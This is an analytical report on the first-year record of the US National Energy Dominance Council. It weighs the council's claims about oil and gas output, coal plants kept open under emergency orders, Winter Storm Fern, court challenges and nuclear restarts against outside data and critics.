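# The US National Energy Dominance Council: its first-year record and how outsiders judged it

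## What the council is and what it said it achieved

The National Energy Dominance Council (NEDC) is a White House body that coordinates federal energy policy. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 14 February 2025. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs the council, Energy Secretary Chris Wright is its vice chair, and a small staff handles the daily work. The council tries to speed up oil and gas projects, mines, pipelines and power plants. It links this work to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI data centers use very large amounts of electricity. At the council's first anniversary, in February 2026, the administration credited it with record fuel production, cheap gasoline, faster permits and a steadier power grid. Most of those results involve many agencies and companies, and outsiders have struggled to work out what the council itself contributed.

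### The executive order

Trump's order, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), gave 19 officials seats on the council: the chair and vice chair; the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce and Transportation; the Attorney General; the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); the budget director; the trade representative; and seven White House policy officials. Burgum also received a standing seat on the National Security Council.

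The council advises the president on how to produce more energy and improve permitting, generation, distribution and exports, and it helps the government cooperate with private companies. It also had to recommend a "National Energy Dominance Strategy" to Trump, with long-range goals that it would pursue through lighter regulation and more private investment. Within 100 days, the council was to propose a public-awareness plan, review the energy markets that matter most to homes, cars and factories, and consult state, local and tribal governments. In that time it was also to advise on what each agency could do under its existing powers to add electricity capacity, approve gas pipelines to places such as New England and Alaska, reopen closed power plants and bring small nuclear reactors online.

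Agencies must help when the chair makes a reasonable request, but only as far as the law permits, and the order does not change any department's legal authority. The council therefore cannot approve a pipeline or order a power plant to keep running, though some of its members can do so as heads of their own departments. Independent regulators with no seat on the council make other decisions. The most important is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales and rules on gas pipelines and export terminals.

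It is unclear whether the council finished the strategy. The Department of Energy's *About NEDC* page repeats the duty to recommend one, almost word for word, but does not include or link to a finished document. The order required the council to recommend a strategy to the president but did not require it to publish one, so a strategy may exist that the public has not seen.

A few power industry terms matter for judging the rest. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment. For large plants it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and the largest AI data centers may need several gigawatts. Energy is the electricity a plant produces over time. A 1 GW plant that is idle for half the year has the same capacity as a 1 GW plant that runs at full power all year, but it produces at most half as much energy. A grid operator balances supply and demand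 across a region from moment to moment. The largest in the United States is PJM, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

### "We don't write papers"

Burgum and six of the council's staff gave their account of its first year on 12 February 2026 at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that works on national security. The setting was friendly, as the moderator, Richard Goldberg, had helped set up the council. In August 2025 he had told Cai and Lefebvre (2025), in *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council*, that the council was working with companies to cut the time needed to start a project from years to days.

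In FDD's transcript *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026), Jarrod Agen, the council's executive director, described it as a "tiger team" that Trump put inside the White House to push projects through the bureaucracy. Brittany Kelm, who handles oil and gas, said a single pipeline may need approvals from two to five federal agencies, and the staff "hand walk" the paperwork from one to the next. A state can still stop the project by refusing its own approval under the Clean Water Act. Kelm added that she would probably be out of a job if Congress reformed permitting.

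Burgum said an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of review, used to take a year and a full environmental impact statement two, but the administration had completed assessments in 12 days and impact statements in 24. He said most of the old timetable was spent waiting, because one office would email the next, which then had 30 days to reply. He named no projects, but the speeds fit a policy listed in *300 Actions the Trump Administration and Congressional Republicans Have Taken*, published by the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that limited reviews to 28 days, and in May it approved a Utah uranium mine under a 14-day review. A short review gets a developer a decision sooner but doesn't settle whether the project will survive in court. Agen complained at length that lawsuits stall projects after they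 have their permits.

"We don't write papers," Burgum told the audience, although the council's founding order asked for a strategy, a plan and a market review. He and his staff preferred to talk about deals. Agen recalled negotiating in Athens until two in the morning so that European energy ministers would not leave without commitments to buy American gas. Such commitments can be far from construction, as the Alaska LNG project shows. It would pipe gas about 800 miles from the North Slope and chill it into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for shipping to Asia. Burgum said he had told the developers that Trump would mention the project in a speech only if they planned to finish it while he was in office. A reporter then pointed out that the developer had made no final investment decision and that, as far as he knew, none of the purchase agreements was binding. John Reiten, a deputy executive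 director, answered that talks were continuing and that the staff hoped to compress years of negotiation into months.

The people doing this work come mostly from industry and government. According to *One Year In*, a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, Agen worked in communications at Lockheed Martin, Kelm at Shell and Valero, and the other deputy director, Blake Deeley, at a trade group for clean power. Peter Lake, the senior director for power, chaired the Texas utility commission after the state's deadly blackouts of February 2021. *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump's Energy Dominance Council* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he was leaving. With his departure, the council's small staff loses its lead official on the electricity questions that matter most for AI.

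### The anniversary figures

Two days after the symposium, the White House marked the anniversary by giving Fox News statistics, which Colton (2026) reported in *Trump trounces Biden energy records in just months*. According to these figures, US crude oil output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. Natural gas output reached 110.1 billion cubic feet a day that November, the most since federal records began in 1973. LNG exports averaged 15 billion cubic feet a day, up from 11 billion under President Joe Biden. Gasoline cost about $2.90 a gallon, 16% below the Biden-era average.

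The oil record is real, but output had been rising for years before Trump's return, as Energy Connects' *Trump Vowed US Energy Dominance. Here's How He's Doing* reported in December 2025. By the White House's own figures, output rose by 1.9 million barrels a day over Biden's four years and by another 0.4 million in 2025, so the annual pace did not increase.

The gasoline figure was accurate when the White House cited it. Rigzone's *EIA Fuel Update Shows Increasing Price Trend for USA Gasoline* quotes an average of $2.902 on 9 February 2026 from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. However, EIA's *U.S. retail gasoline prices fall below $3 per gallon* (2025) attributed the decline to cheaper crude oil, which typically makes up about half the pump price.

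Crude prices rose after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two weeks after the council's anniversary. *U.S. gas prices are falling—but these states face a spike* (Silverman, 2026) reports figures from the motorists' association AAA showing that gasoline peaked at about $4.56 a gallon on 21 May. The official average was $4.153 on 2 November, $1.13 more than a year earlier (EIA, *Gasoline and Diesel Fuel Update*, 2026). Two weeks later it was $3.805, according to EIA data in *Gas Prices by State and Region* (Money Tracker Daily, 2026), and AAA's average on 28 November was $3.53, about 50 cents above the year before. Production kept growing during this period. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that in 2026 crude output will rise to 13.9 million barrels a day and LNG exports to 18 billion cubic feet a day, while gasoline will average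 $3.91, against $3.10 in 2025. Record output did not keep the war from raising gasoline prices, so it is hard to credit the council's production drive with February's low price.

None of these headline figures measures electricity. Gas output comes closest, since gas-fired plants generate about 40% of US power, but exported gas does not fuel those plants, and EIA expects their share to be the same in 2026 as in 2025. The claims most relevant to whether the council helped to power AI are those Lake made at the symposium under the slogan "stabilize, optimize, grow". He cited 17 GW of mostly coal-fired plants that stayed open, better use of existing plants and of backup generators at data centers, new executive orders on nuclear power, and an agreement with the governors in PJM's territory.

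### Who gets the credit

At the symposium, Burgum praised the council's "amazing list of accomplishments" and said that by NEDC, "what I mean, by extension, is all of these cabinet leaders". Under that definition, nearly anything the administration does about energy counts as the council's work. As an example, he cited the EPA's repeal that same day of the finding that had been the basis for its greenhouse-gas rules.

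The council's list of results includes LNG exports, though the policy change behind them came before the council. A company that wants to export LNG to most countries needs an authorization from the Energy Department and, for the terminal, an order from FERC. The Biden administration had paused new export authorizations. Trump ordered the department to resume processing them on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks before the council existed, and Wright issued the first approval, for Louisiana's Commonwealth LNG project, on the day Trump founded it. Both dates come from the American Energy Alliance. FERC was also moving quickly. Lake recounted a call from its then chairman, David Rosner, who had cleared his last LNG certificate and wanted more applications.

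Kelm said the council used the "convening power" of the White House to see that both agencies finished their work, and to assure foreign buyers that the gas would come. That may well have helped, but she also said the new projects would start up closer to 2030. The jump in exports that the White House celebrated in 2025 must therefore have come from terminals that companies had started building earlier, and any effect of the council's approvals on exports will mostly come later.

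Other parts of the government claim the same results without crediting the council. The White House's *American Energy Dominance Is Back Under President Trump*, a list for his State of the Union address in February 2026, puts the LNG export record first and never mentions the council. The Department of Energy's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* page credits the department with the emergency orders that kept power plants available, while Burgum said the administration had kept them available "through the NEDC", through Trump and through those same orders.

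The council may still have sped up some projects. An official who gets two agencies to talk to each other can save a project a year of delay without leaving a trace in either agency's records. Showing that this happened would require a dated account of a stuck permit, what the staff did, and how soon the permit moved afterwards. The anniversary speeches and figures included no such account. The closest was Deeley's anecdote about a utility he did not name, which was startled by how fast a pipeline got its permit.

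### Judgments on the council as an institution

For *‘Black box’*, an article in the trade publication E&E News, Anchondo and Stevenson (2025) asked analysts at about the 100-day mark what the council was doing. The White House had not disclosed who worked for the council or how often its members met. The first executive director had already left. The Interior Department did not answer questions about staff, meetings or priorities. Its spokesperson said instead that prices for many goods had declined since the council began.

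The sharpest critic in the survey was Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He thought coordinating energy policy across agencies was reasonable, but he called the council "not particularly transparent" and compared the administration's decision-making to a black box. He also objected to the administration's reliance on executive orders. A pipeline or a reactor takes years to build, and the next president can revoke an order in a day. Without legislation, he argued, the administration would have no lasting effect on energy policy. Kelm effectively conceded much of this nine months later in the remark about permitting reform. Helping individual permits through the process by hand is a substitute for changing the law, and it lasts only as long as someone is there to do it.

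Supporters approved of how little the council had published. Jeremy Harrell, who runs the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath, expected "direct action" by agencies instead of reports, and cited an order on critical minerals that brought several departments together. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation wanted the council to copy the White House's economic and domestic policy councils, which coordinate the cabinet without publishing reports. Brigham McCown of the Hudson Institute praised the council's convening power and thought it was too early to look for failings. Carla Sands of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, said that energy issues from every department were "funneling up" to the council, as Trump and Burgum had intended.

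The two camps largely agree about how the council operates. Furchtgott-Roth's comparison is a fair defense of a coordinating staff, since presidents have long used such staffs and they seldom work in public. The defense is weaker when the administration credits that staff with national results, because outsiders have no way to check the claim.

The council became somewhat more open. By its anniversary, staff were taking reporters' questions on a public stage, and *Trump’s ‘energy dominance’ council in search of projects to champion* (Stevenson and Anchondo, 2026) could describe its work as helping individual projects get built, so long as they were not wind or solar. Tiber Creek Group, whose clients have an interest in knowing whom to approach at the White House, listed six accomplishments. Five begin with a form of "coordinate" and the sixth with "supports", which probably suits a body with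 no powers of its own. Secrecy was still the central complaint in October 2026, when the New Republic published *Trump’s Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (Elder, 2026). In the American Prospect, *Doug Burgum, the Regime Toady of Our Time* (Brown and Aguilar Rosenthal, 2026) had already accused the council's chair of adopting Trump's excesses as his own.

### Counting actions

Advocacy groups that favor fossil fuels marked the year by publishing tallies of actions and accomplishments. The American Energy Alliance's *What a Difference a Year Makes* listed more than 250 actions in January 2026, and the group's count reached 300 by the eve of the State of the Union. Power The Future (2026) announced a site listing 47 accomplishments, a number that matches Trump's place as the 47th president. The list's introduction, in Power The Future's *President Trump's First-Year Energy Record*, claims that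 faster permitting, more drilling and greater grid reliability resulted.

The longer list is useful for checking that something happened and which agency did it, because its entries are dated and most link to an official announcement. Together, the entries clearly show the direction of policy and the pace of announcements.

The total of 300 is much less informative. Three single-day announcements, by the EPA, the Energy Department and the Interior Department, account for 76 of the entries. The Energy Department's package accounts for 38 of those, including the repeal of efficiency standards for microwave ovens and ice makers. Entries 128 and 129, on a hydrogen modeling tool, are identical. The Utah uranium mine appears once for Interior's announcement of a fast review and again for its approval of the project. The list counts rules on power-plant emissions once when the EPA said it would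 reconsider them and again when it proposed to repeal them, and neither entry records a final repeal. One entry is a speech in London. Entry 20 is the council's own creation, and entry 157 is its members' attendance at the announcement of four contracts between American LNG producers and JERA, a Japanese buyer. A terminal that may ship gas for decades counts the same as a faucet standard. The list also doesn't separate what the council caused from what an agency would have done anyway, or give the gigawatts that any action added to the grid.

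Among opponents, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, listed eight harms in LCV's *Trump's first year* (2026) and said energy prices rose 13% over the year. Gasoline prices fell over the same period, so the two sides are evidently measuring different prices. The league put the federal orders that kept aging coal plants from closing at the top of its list, while Burgum counted them among the council's best achievements.

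## Coal plants kept open

The council's biggest electricity claim was that coal plants totaling 17 GW stayed open in 2025 because the administration intervened. Burgum credited Wright's emergency orders with the whole amount. The plants under those orders have stayed open, but they make up only about a fifth of the 17 GW. A federal appeals court has since ruled that the first order was unlawful.

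### How the orders work

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to operate during a war, or when the secretary finds that an emergency exists. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), which went against Wright, quotes the law's list of emergency causes: a sudden rise in demand; a shortage of electricity, facilities, or fuel or water for power plants; or "other causes". An order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can then issue another.

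Lavelle reports in *Trump admin defends its coal must-run orders in court* that earlier secretaries used this power only occasionally, mostly during winter storms and hurricanes. Wright has also used it for stay-open orders, which keep a plant available past its planned retirement. The grid operator still decides when the plant runs, so a plant can comply with an order while sitting idle for the full 90 days.

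The first stay-open order went to the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan on 23 May 2025, eight days before it was due to close. By the council's anniversary, orders covered five coal plants and Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which burns oil and gas. The table gives each coal plant's nameplate capacity from the Department of Energy's *The Trump Administration Is Reaffirming Coal’s Role In American Energy Dominance* (2026) and a lower capacity from EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). The EIA figures are probably lower because they count what a plant can deliver in practice.

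| Coal plant | First order | Nameplate (MW) | EIA capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 23 May 2025 | 1,560 | 1,331 |
| Centralia Unit 2, Washington | 16 December 2025 | 730 | 670 |
| R.M. Schahfer Units 17 and 18, Indiana | 23 December 2025 | 847 | 722 |
| F.B. Culley Unit 2, Indiana | 23 December 2025 | 104 | 90 |
| Craig Unit 1, Colorado | 30 December 2025 | 446 | 427 |
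| Total | | 3,687 | 3,240 |

### Where the 17 GW comes from

The orders therefore account for 3.2 to 3.7 GW, or 19% to 22% of the 17 GW claimed. At the symposium, Burgum cited the 17 GW and then said that tens of millions of people would have lost power "if we had not last year ordered those plants to stay open", according to FDD's transcript. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) of 4 June repeats the 17 GW but separates the plants that Wright kept open by order, six by then, from more than 15 whose owners "voluntarily reversed" their plans. It doesn't give the names or capacity of those plants. If the two groups make up the full 17 GW, the owners' decisions account for more than 13 GW.

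Lake told the symposium that the country would have lost the 17 GW within the previous 10 or 12 months, but EIA's figures show that at the start of 2025 owners planned to retire half that amount, 8.5 GW, during the year. They retired 2.6 GW, postponed the retirement of 4.8 GW and canceled the retirement of 1.1 GW. The 5.9 GW that stayed open includes plants under orders. To reach 17 GW, the department must be counting plants with later retirement dates, such as the 1.2 GW whose owners dropped plans to close in 2027.

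Some of the coal capacity kept open may still close soon. According to the EIA, the owners of three plants postponed 2025 retirements without an order. One of the three, Colorado's Comanche plant, is now due to retire capacity in December 2026.

Rising demand is the most obvious alternative explanation for the voluntary reversals. DeSmog (2025), a news site critical of the fossil fuel industry, found that at least 15 coal plants had delayed retirement since Trump took office, and attributed most of the delays to expected growth in electricity use, largely from AI data centers. Its list includes some plants under orders, so it is not the same group as the department's. An owner who expects demand to grow has a reason to keep an old plant open regardless of who is president. Retirements had also been falling since 2022, when owners closed 13.7 GW.

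The administration probably influenced some owners. It has loosened pollution limits, which spares plants costly upgrades, and it is spending public money on repairs, as PBS reported. The Energy Department announced $625 million for the coal industry in September 2025. The EPA and the Energy Department are mostly responsible for these measures. The most specific link to the council is Burgum's remark that Lake was helping to write the executive orders on the grid.

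### Winter Storm Fern

The orders had their first hard test during Winter Storm Fern and the cold that followed, from 23 January to 10 February 2026. Burgum's blackout claim was about this storm, and Wright said that saving the coal industry had saved hundreds of lives.

Two of the five coal plants, Centralia and Craig, were outside the storm region. Kempe reports in *Trump's DOE keeps forcing coal plants to stay open. Here's the latest* that Centralia has sat idle since its order and that a faulty valve took Craig offline in December. The other three are in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. One of Schahfer's two units had broken before Wright ordered the plant to stay open.

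The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) of 6 February gives the output of those three plants from 21 January to 1 February. Campbell ran at more than 650 MW every day, Schahfer at more than 285 MW every day, and Culley at about 30 MW almost every day. These figures add up to 965 MW, a little under 1% of MISO's peak demand of about 104,000 MW.

*Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* (Goggin 2026) argues from these numbers that the plants were unreliable and unnecessary. Goggin calculated that they ran at 29% to 42% of nameplate capacity. He also noted that MISO had more than 965 MW to spare throughout the storm and reached only the second of five emergency steps, the last of which is cutting off customers. He wrote for the Niskanen Center, a think tank that had filed a brief against the department in the Campbell case. His argument that the plants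 were unreliable is the weaker one, because the department's figures for Campbell and Schahfer are minimums and the plants may have produced more when demand peaked. His argument that they were unnecessary is stronger, though it relies on the same minimums. Even at full nameplate capacity, the three plants would have met only about 2.4% of MISO's peak demand.

The grid was nevertheless under strain. MISO recorded 38 to 44 GW of unplanned outages a day from 23 to 25 January and blamed poor generator performance for its emergency declaration, according to RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026). Nationally, operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level. Jim Robb, head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, called the storm "a near-miss event", according to Power Magazine.

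The best official support for Wright came in September, when FERC and NERC published a joint review. They found no significant disruptions to the power system and listed his emergency orders among five reasons for this. However, the department had issued or extended 20 orders during the storm and the Florida cold snap that followed, many to let plants run at full output or make backup generators available. FERC's summary does not separate the effect of these other orders from that of the stay-open orders.

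Supporters of coal argue more broadly that the coal fleet as a whole kept the power on during Winter Storm Fern. RealClearWire's *Winter Storm Fern Proved Coal Is Still the Power Grid’s Reliable Backbone* (2026) cited gas prices above $30 per million British thermal units in parts of PJM. In *How the US power system coped with the threat from Winter Storm*, written for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Crooks credited both gas and coal plants with preventing blackouts for most consumers. Goggin's own data partly support this argument. At peak demand in MISO, PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for the central plains, coal supplied about 77.6 GW, twice as much as wind and solar together. Coal delivered 92% of what planners expected, while gas delivered 69%. But only a small share of that coal power came from plants under orders, so the fleet's performance is little evidence of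 whether the orders were needed.

*The Renewable IN-FERN-O*, an article in the pro-coal newsletter Energy Bad Boys, defended the orders as an insurance policy. At 1 a.m. on 24 January, MISO's 33 GW wind fleet was producing about 2.4 GW, roughly what the three coal plants could have supplied at full capacity. By the peak hours of 26 and 27 January, wind and solar were producing more than 23 GW. The insurance argument is reasonable in principle, since a backup plant can be worth paying for even in a winter when nobody needs it. But it is an argument about risk and cost, and it does not support Burgum's claim that tens of millions of people would have lost power.

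The administration's account also included backup generators. Before the storm, Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use generators at data centers and other large sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* estimated that more than 35 GW was available nationwide, and Lake repeated the number at the symposium. Analysts at the research firm Capstone estimated 9 GW, some of it already enrolled in programs that pay customers to use less grid power. They told Utility Dive that Wright's offer was "a political tactic" because grid operators could not dispatch the generators.

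PJM got permission to call on backup generators as a last resort but did not expect to need them. It had forecast demand above its winter record of 147 GW, but the actual peak stayed below 140 GW, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor. PJM suggested that milder temperatures than forecast and buildings closing for the storm may have reduced demand.

The Energy Department's February fact sheet reported only one amount of backup power, about 300 MW in Florida on 2 February, which is less than 1% of the 35 GW. More than 100 local entities took part, and hundreds of Publix grocery stores ran their own generators. This power was useful in a cold snap, but it falls far short of proving that data centers can serve as a national reserve.

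Roughly a million people did lose power during Fern. Wright told GovCIO Media that almost all of these outages happened because ice brought down local lines, which no power plant can prevent (*DOE Strengthened Grid, Cyber Defenses During Winter Storm Fern*). The department has since softened its language, quoting Wright in November as saying that keeping coal plants available had "likely saved lives".

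### What the orders cost

Campbell has the longest record, and several cost figures for it are in circulation:

- $43 million in net costs "so far", from a lawyer for the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, in court on 15 May 2026.
- $135 million for about seven months, reported by PBS.
- $180 million in net losses through 31 March 2026, which Consumers reported, according to NRDC's *What Wright Gets Wrong About Dirty, Ugly Coal*.
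- $336 million, a Sierra Club estimate that NRDC, an environmental group that joined the lawsuit, also cites.
- More than $300 million "spent" by November 2026, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

Much of the difference comes from revenue, because a net figure subtracts Campbell's electricity sales from the cost of fuel, staff and repairs, while gross spending does not. The dates of the figures also matter. The $180 million works out to about $18 million a month, and at that rate the net cost alone would have passed $300 million by mid-November. The latest figure could therefore be gross spending or an updated net cost.

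The Sierra Club's number is an outside estimate and appears to cover a few more months than the $180 million does. The extra months can explain only part of the $156 million gap, and different assumptions about costs and revenue probably explain the rest. The $43 million is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. The lawyer may have meant only the first 90-day order, the one before the court.

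Kempe cites a Sierra Club tally that puts the cost of all the stay-open orders at roughly $430 million as of 6 August 2026. Further costs may be large. Kempe reports that Schahfer's owner estimates it may have to spend over $1 billion by the end of 2027 to fix the broken unit and keep the plant running. The plant went out of service for repairs in February 2026, and in May the owner did not expect it back until the fall. Running Craig for a year could cost up to $150 million, by some estimates.

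Several owners opposed the orders. Culley's owner, CenterPoint Energy, asked the department in February not to renew the order for its unit, which it called unreliable and unnecessary. Two cooperatives that own part of Craig asked the department to reconsider the order for that plant. Wright kept both orders in place, and in June he issued one for a sixth coal plant, Stanton in Florida.

The department argues that keeping old plants open is cheaper than building new ones. In a June fact sheet, it estimated that saving or supporting more than 40 GW of coal capacity had avoided about $50 billion in new construction. That reasoning doesn't fit Campbell, though it could hold for a plant that nobody has replaced. Michigan's regulators and MISO had already approved a plan under which new and expanded sources would more than make up for Campbell's output. Consumers Energy had expected its wider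 strategy, which included closing Campbell, to save customers $600 million through 2040. It now wants to recover the cost of the orders from Midwestern customers, and FERC is deciding how to divide that cost.

### The court ruling and what followed

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order. At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, argued that Wright did not have to wait for a blackout and that Congress had left it to him to decide "how much risk is too much risk". Stander added that a retired coal plant is hard to bring back, so the planned closure was a sensible moment to act. He relied on NERC's warning about the summer of 2025. He also cited the department's reliability report, which projected a hundredfold rise in outage risk by 2030 but came out after the first order.

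Benjamin Chagnon, who represented the environmental groups, replied that NERC had warned of thinner reserves, which operators could handle by importing power or reducing demand. A driver who sees a red light ahead, he said, uses the regular brake before the emergency brake. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked Stander what would limit the secretary's discretion, and Judge Robert Wilkins asked Michigan's lawyer whether climate change could count as an emergency.

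The D.C. Circuit ruled against the department on 11 September. Writing for the three-judge panel, Pillard read "emergency" as a risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action. The situation must also require federal action in particular. She based the second condition on the order of the statute. Section 202(a) lets utilities and states coordinate voluntarily, 202(b) allows federal orders when a state or utility asks for one, and 202(c) comes after both, as a last resort. She also relied on the fact that states have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century. The department's reading, she wrote, would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and bypass that state's planning. Howland (2026) reported in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* that the court also warned that this reading "invites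 frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

The court vacated the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025. By the time it ruled, Wright had issued his sixth order for the plant. The case did not cover the orders for other plants, which states and environmental groups are challenging separately. The court's reasoning seriously threatens all of those orders, since most of the plants' owners also spent years planning the closures with state regulators.

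In late October the department asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported that a coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid".

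Without waiting for an answer, Wright issued a seventh Campbell order on 13 November, which runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) said that the original emergency persisted, cited Fern as evidence and repeated the 17 GW claim. Bridge Michigan ran an Associated Press report under the headline *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026). "Defying" may be too strong legally, because an appeals court's ruling normally takes formal effect only once the court has dealt with a timely rehearing request. Still, the new order rests on a reading of the law that the panel rejected. Environmental groups told Walton they were "evaluating all legal options".

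Owners plan to close more than 20 coal units before Trump's term ends, starting in December 2026 at Comanche and at Minnesota's Sherburne County plant. Burgum has said his goal is to keep every coal plant open.

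## New nuclear and gas plants

Old coal plants can cover some of the growth in electricity demand, but large AI data centers also need new supply. Burgum set a high standard for new projects at the February symposium, saying, "We don't do ground-breakings. We do ribbon-cuttings." By early December 2026, the two nuclear plants that the Energy Department is helping to restart were not producing power, and the two gas pipelines that Trump revived were unfinished. The country was adding capacity at its fastest pace in more than 20 years, but most of the new capacity was solar and battery storage.

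### From an order to usable power

A new power plant usually goes through five stages: a policy order, permits, financing, construction and operation. An order only tells agencies what to do, and a company still needs permits and financing to build. A finished plant must pass tests and connect to the grid before it can supply power. The stages often overlap, and a project can return to an earlier stage if a court cancels a permit.

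| Project | Size | February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades nuclear restart, Michigan | 805 MW | Restoration work, no fuel loaded | Fuel loaded, final tests ahead |
| Crane nuclear restart, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restoration work, with a federal loan | Restoration work, environmental review finished |
| Upgrades to Constellation's reactors | 1,100 MW | No federal loan offer | Conditional loan offer |
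| Small test reactors | No grid power | Construction | Four chain reactions, no grid power |
| Ten large reactors | Roughly 10,000 MW | Planning | Federal financing for early parts orders |
| Northeast Supply Enhancement pipeline | 0.4 billion cubic feet a day | State permits in hand | Construction begun, one state permit lost |
| Constitution pipeline | 0.65 billion cubic feet a day | Seeking permits | Seeking permits, with federal aid |

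### The nuclear orders and the 400 GW goal

Lake told the symposium that he and his colleagues had given Trump four executive orders on nuclear power "in six weeks' time". Trump signed them in May 2025. Lake called them the biggest reform of civilian nuclear power in half a century. The orders are among the few results that council staff say they drafted themselves, although Lake added that the staff had worked with the rest of the government.

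The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026) lists the four orders. One promotes advanced reactors for national security, and another calls for reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors. The other two cover reactor testing at the Energy Department and the industries that supply nuclear plants.

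Trump aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050, according to the Department of Energy's *UNLEASHING THE GOLDEN ERA OF ENERGY DOMINANCE AND LOWERING PRICES*. That means adding 300 GW in 26 years, or about 11.5 GW a year. If capacity is still about 100 GW at the end of 2026, the required average rises to 12.5 GW a year, equivalent to 15 or 16 plants the size of Palisades. If growth begins only in 2035, the average rises to almost 19 GW a year. Any reactor closures in the meantime would increase the new capacity needed.

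The projects with federal support are small by comparison. The two restarts would add 1.6 GW. A department program that began in March 2026 is meant to add 2.5 GW of nuclear capacity by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029. In June the department announced financing for parts that take a long time to manufacture, to speed up ten large reactors of roughly 1 GW each. Together, these projects would add at most about 17 GW, or 16 months of growth at the pace the goal requires.

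### Four test reactors by the Fourth of July

The order on reactor testing has the best record so far. Its target required companies to build and operate test reactors and bring at least three to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). The Energy Department would authorize the tests itself.

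Four companies met the deadline. The Energy Department celebrated Antares Nuclear's success on 4 June and announced Valar Atomics' on 18 June, and Deployable Energy followed on 30 June. Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) reported that Aalo started its chain reaction at 12:20 a.m. that day. Antares, Valar and Aalo came from the pilot program that the department had set up to meet the target, so the administration met its goal even without Deployable, which belonged to a newer federal program.

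Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for ClearPath, said the goal had proved "conservative". Aalo moved unusually fast, going from breaking ground to a self-sustaining chain reaction in eight months. The department says no new privately developed reactor cooled by anything other than ordinary water had reached that point in the United States for more than 40 years. The council has a stronger claim to credit here than for LNG exports, because its staff drafted the order that set the deadline for the department's program.

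None of this supplied electricity to the grid. Antares, Valar and Aalo all ran zero-power tests, which sustain a chain reaction at too low a level to produce useful electricity. The tests give engineers evidence about the fuel, controls and core physics, but much less about whether a reactor can run at full power for years or make electricity at a competitive price.

Aalo still has much work to do. Its test unit was a full-scale, zero-power version of a planned 10 MW reactor. The company is working on a second reactor, which it expects to power a data center on the same site in 2027. It then wants to sell AI companies 50 MW plants, each with several reactors. A 1 GW data center would need 20 of those plants. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*, Aalo hopes to reach commercial use by 2029 and planned to begin its NRC application later in 2026.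 The administration hopes data from the tests will speed up such applications.

### Restarts and loans

Restarting a closed plant is quicker than building one, because the reactor, turbines and grid connection already exist. Palisades, a nuclear plant on Lake Michigan, closed in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it. It would be the first US reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning.

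Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026 but had to stop when a fuel assembly tilted after workers had set it in place. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve it. Wright toured the plant on 29 October and hoped for a restart by the end of November (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). On 30 November the reactor was in cold shutdown, with all 204 fuel assemblies loaded and the coolant below 200 degrees Fahrenheit (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start a chain reaction, connect the generator and raise the power in steps. The reactor did not restart by the date Wright had hoped for, but it could still restart in December.

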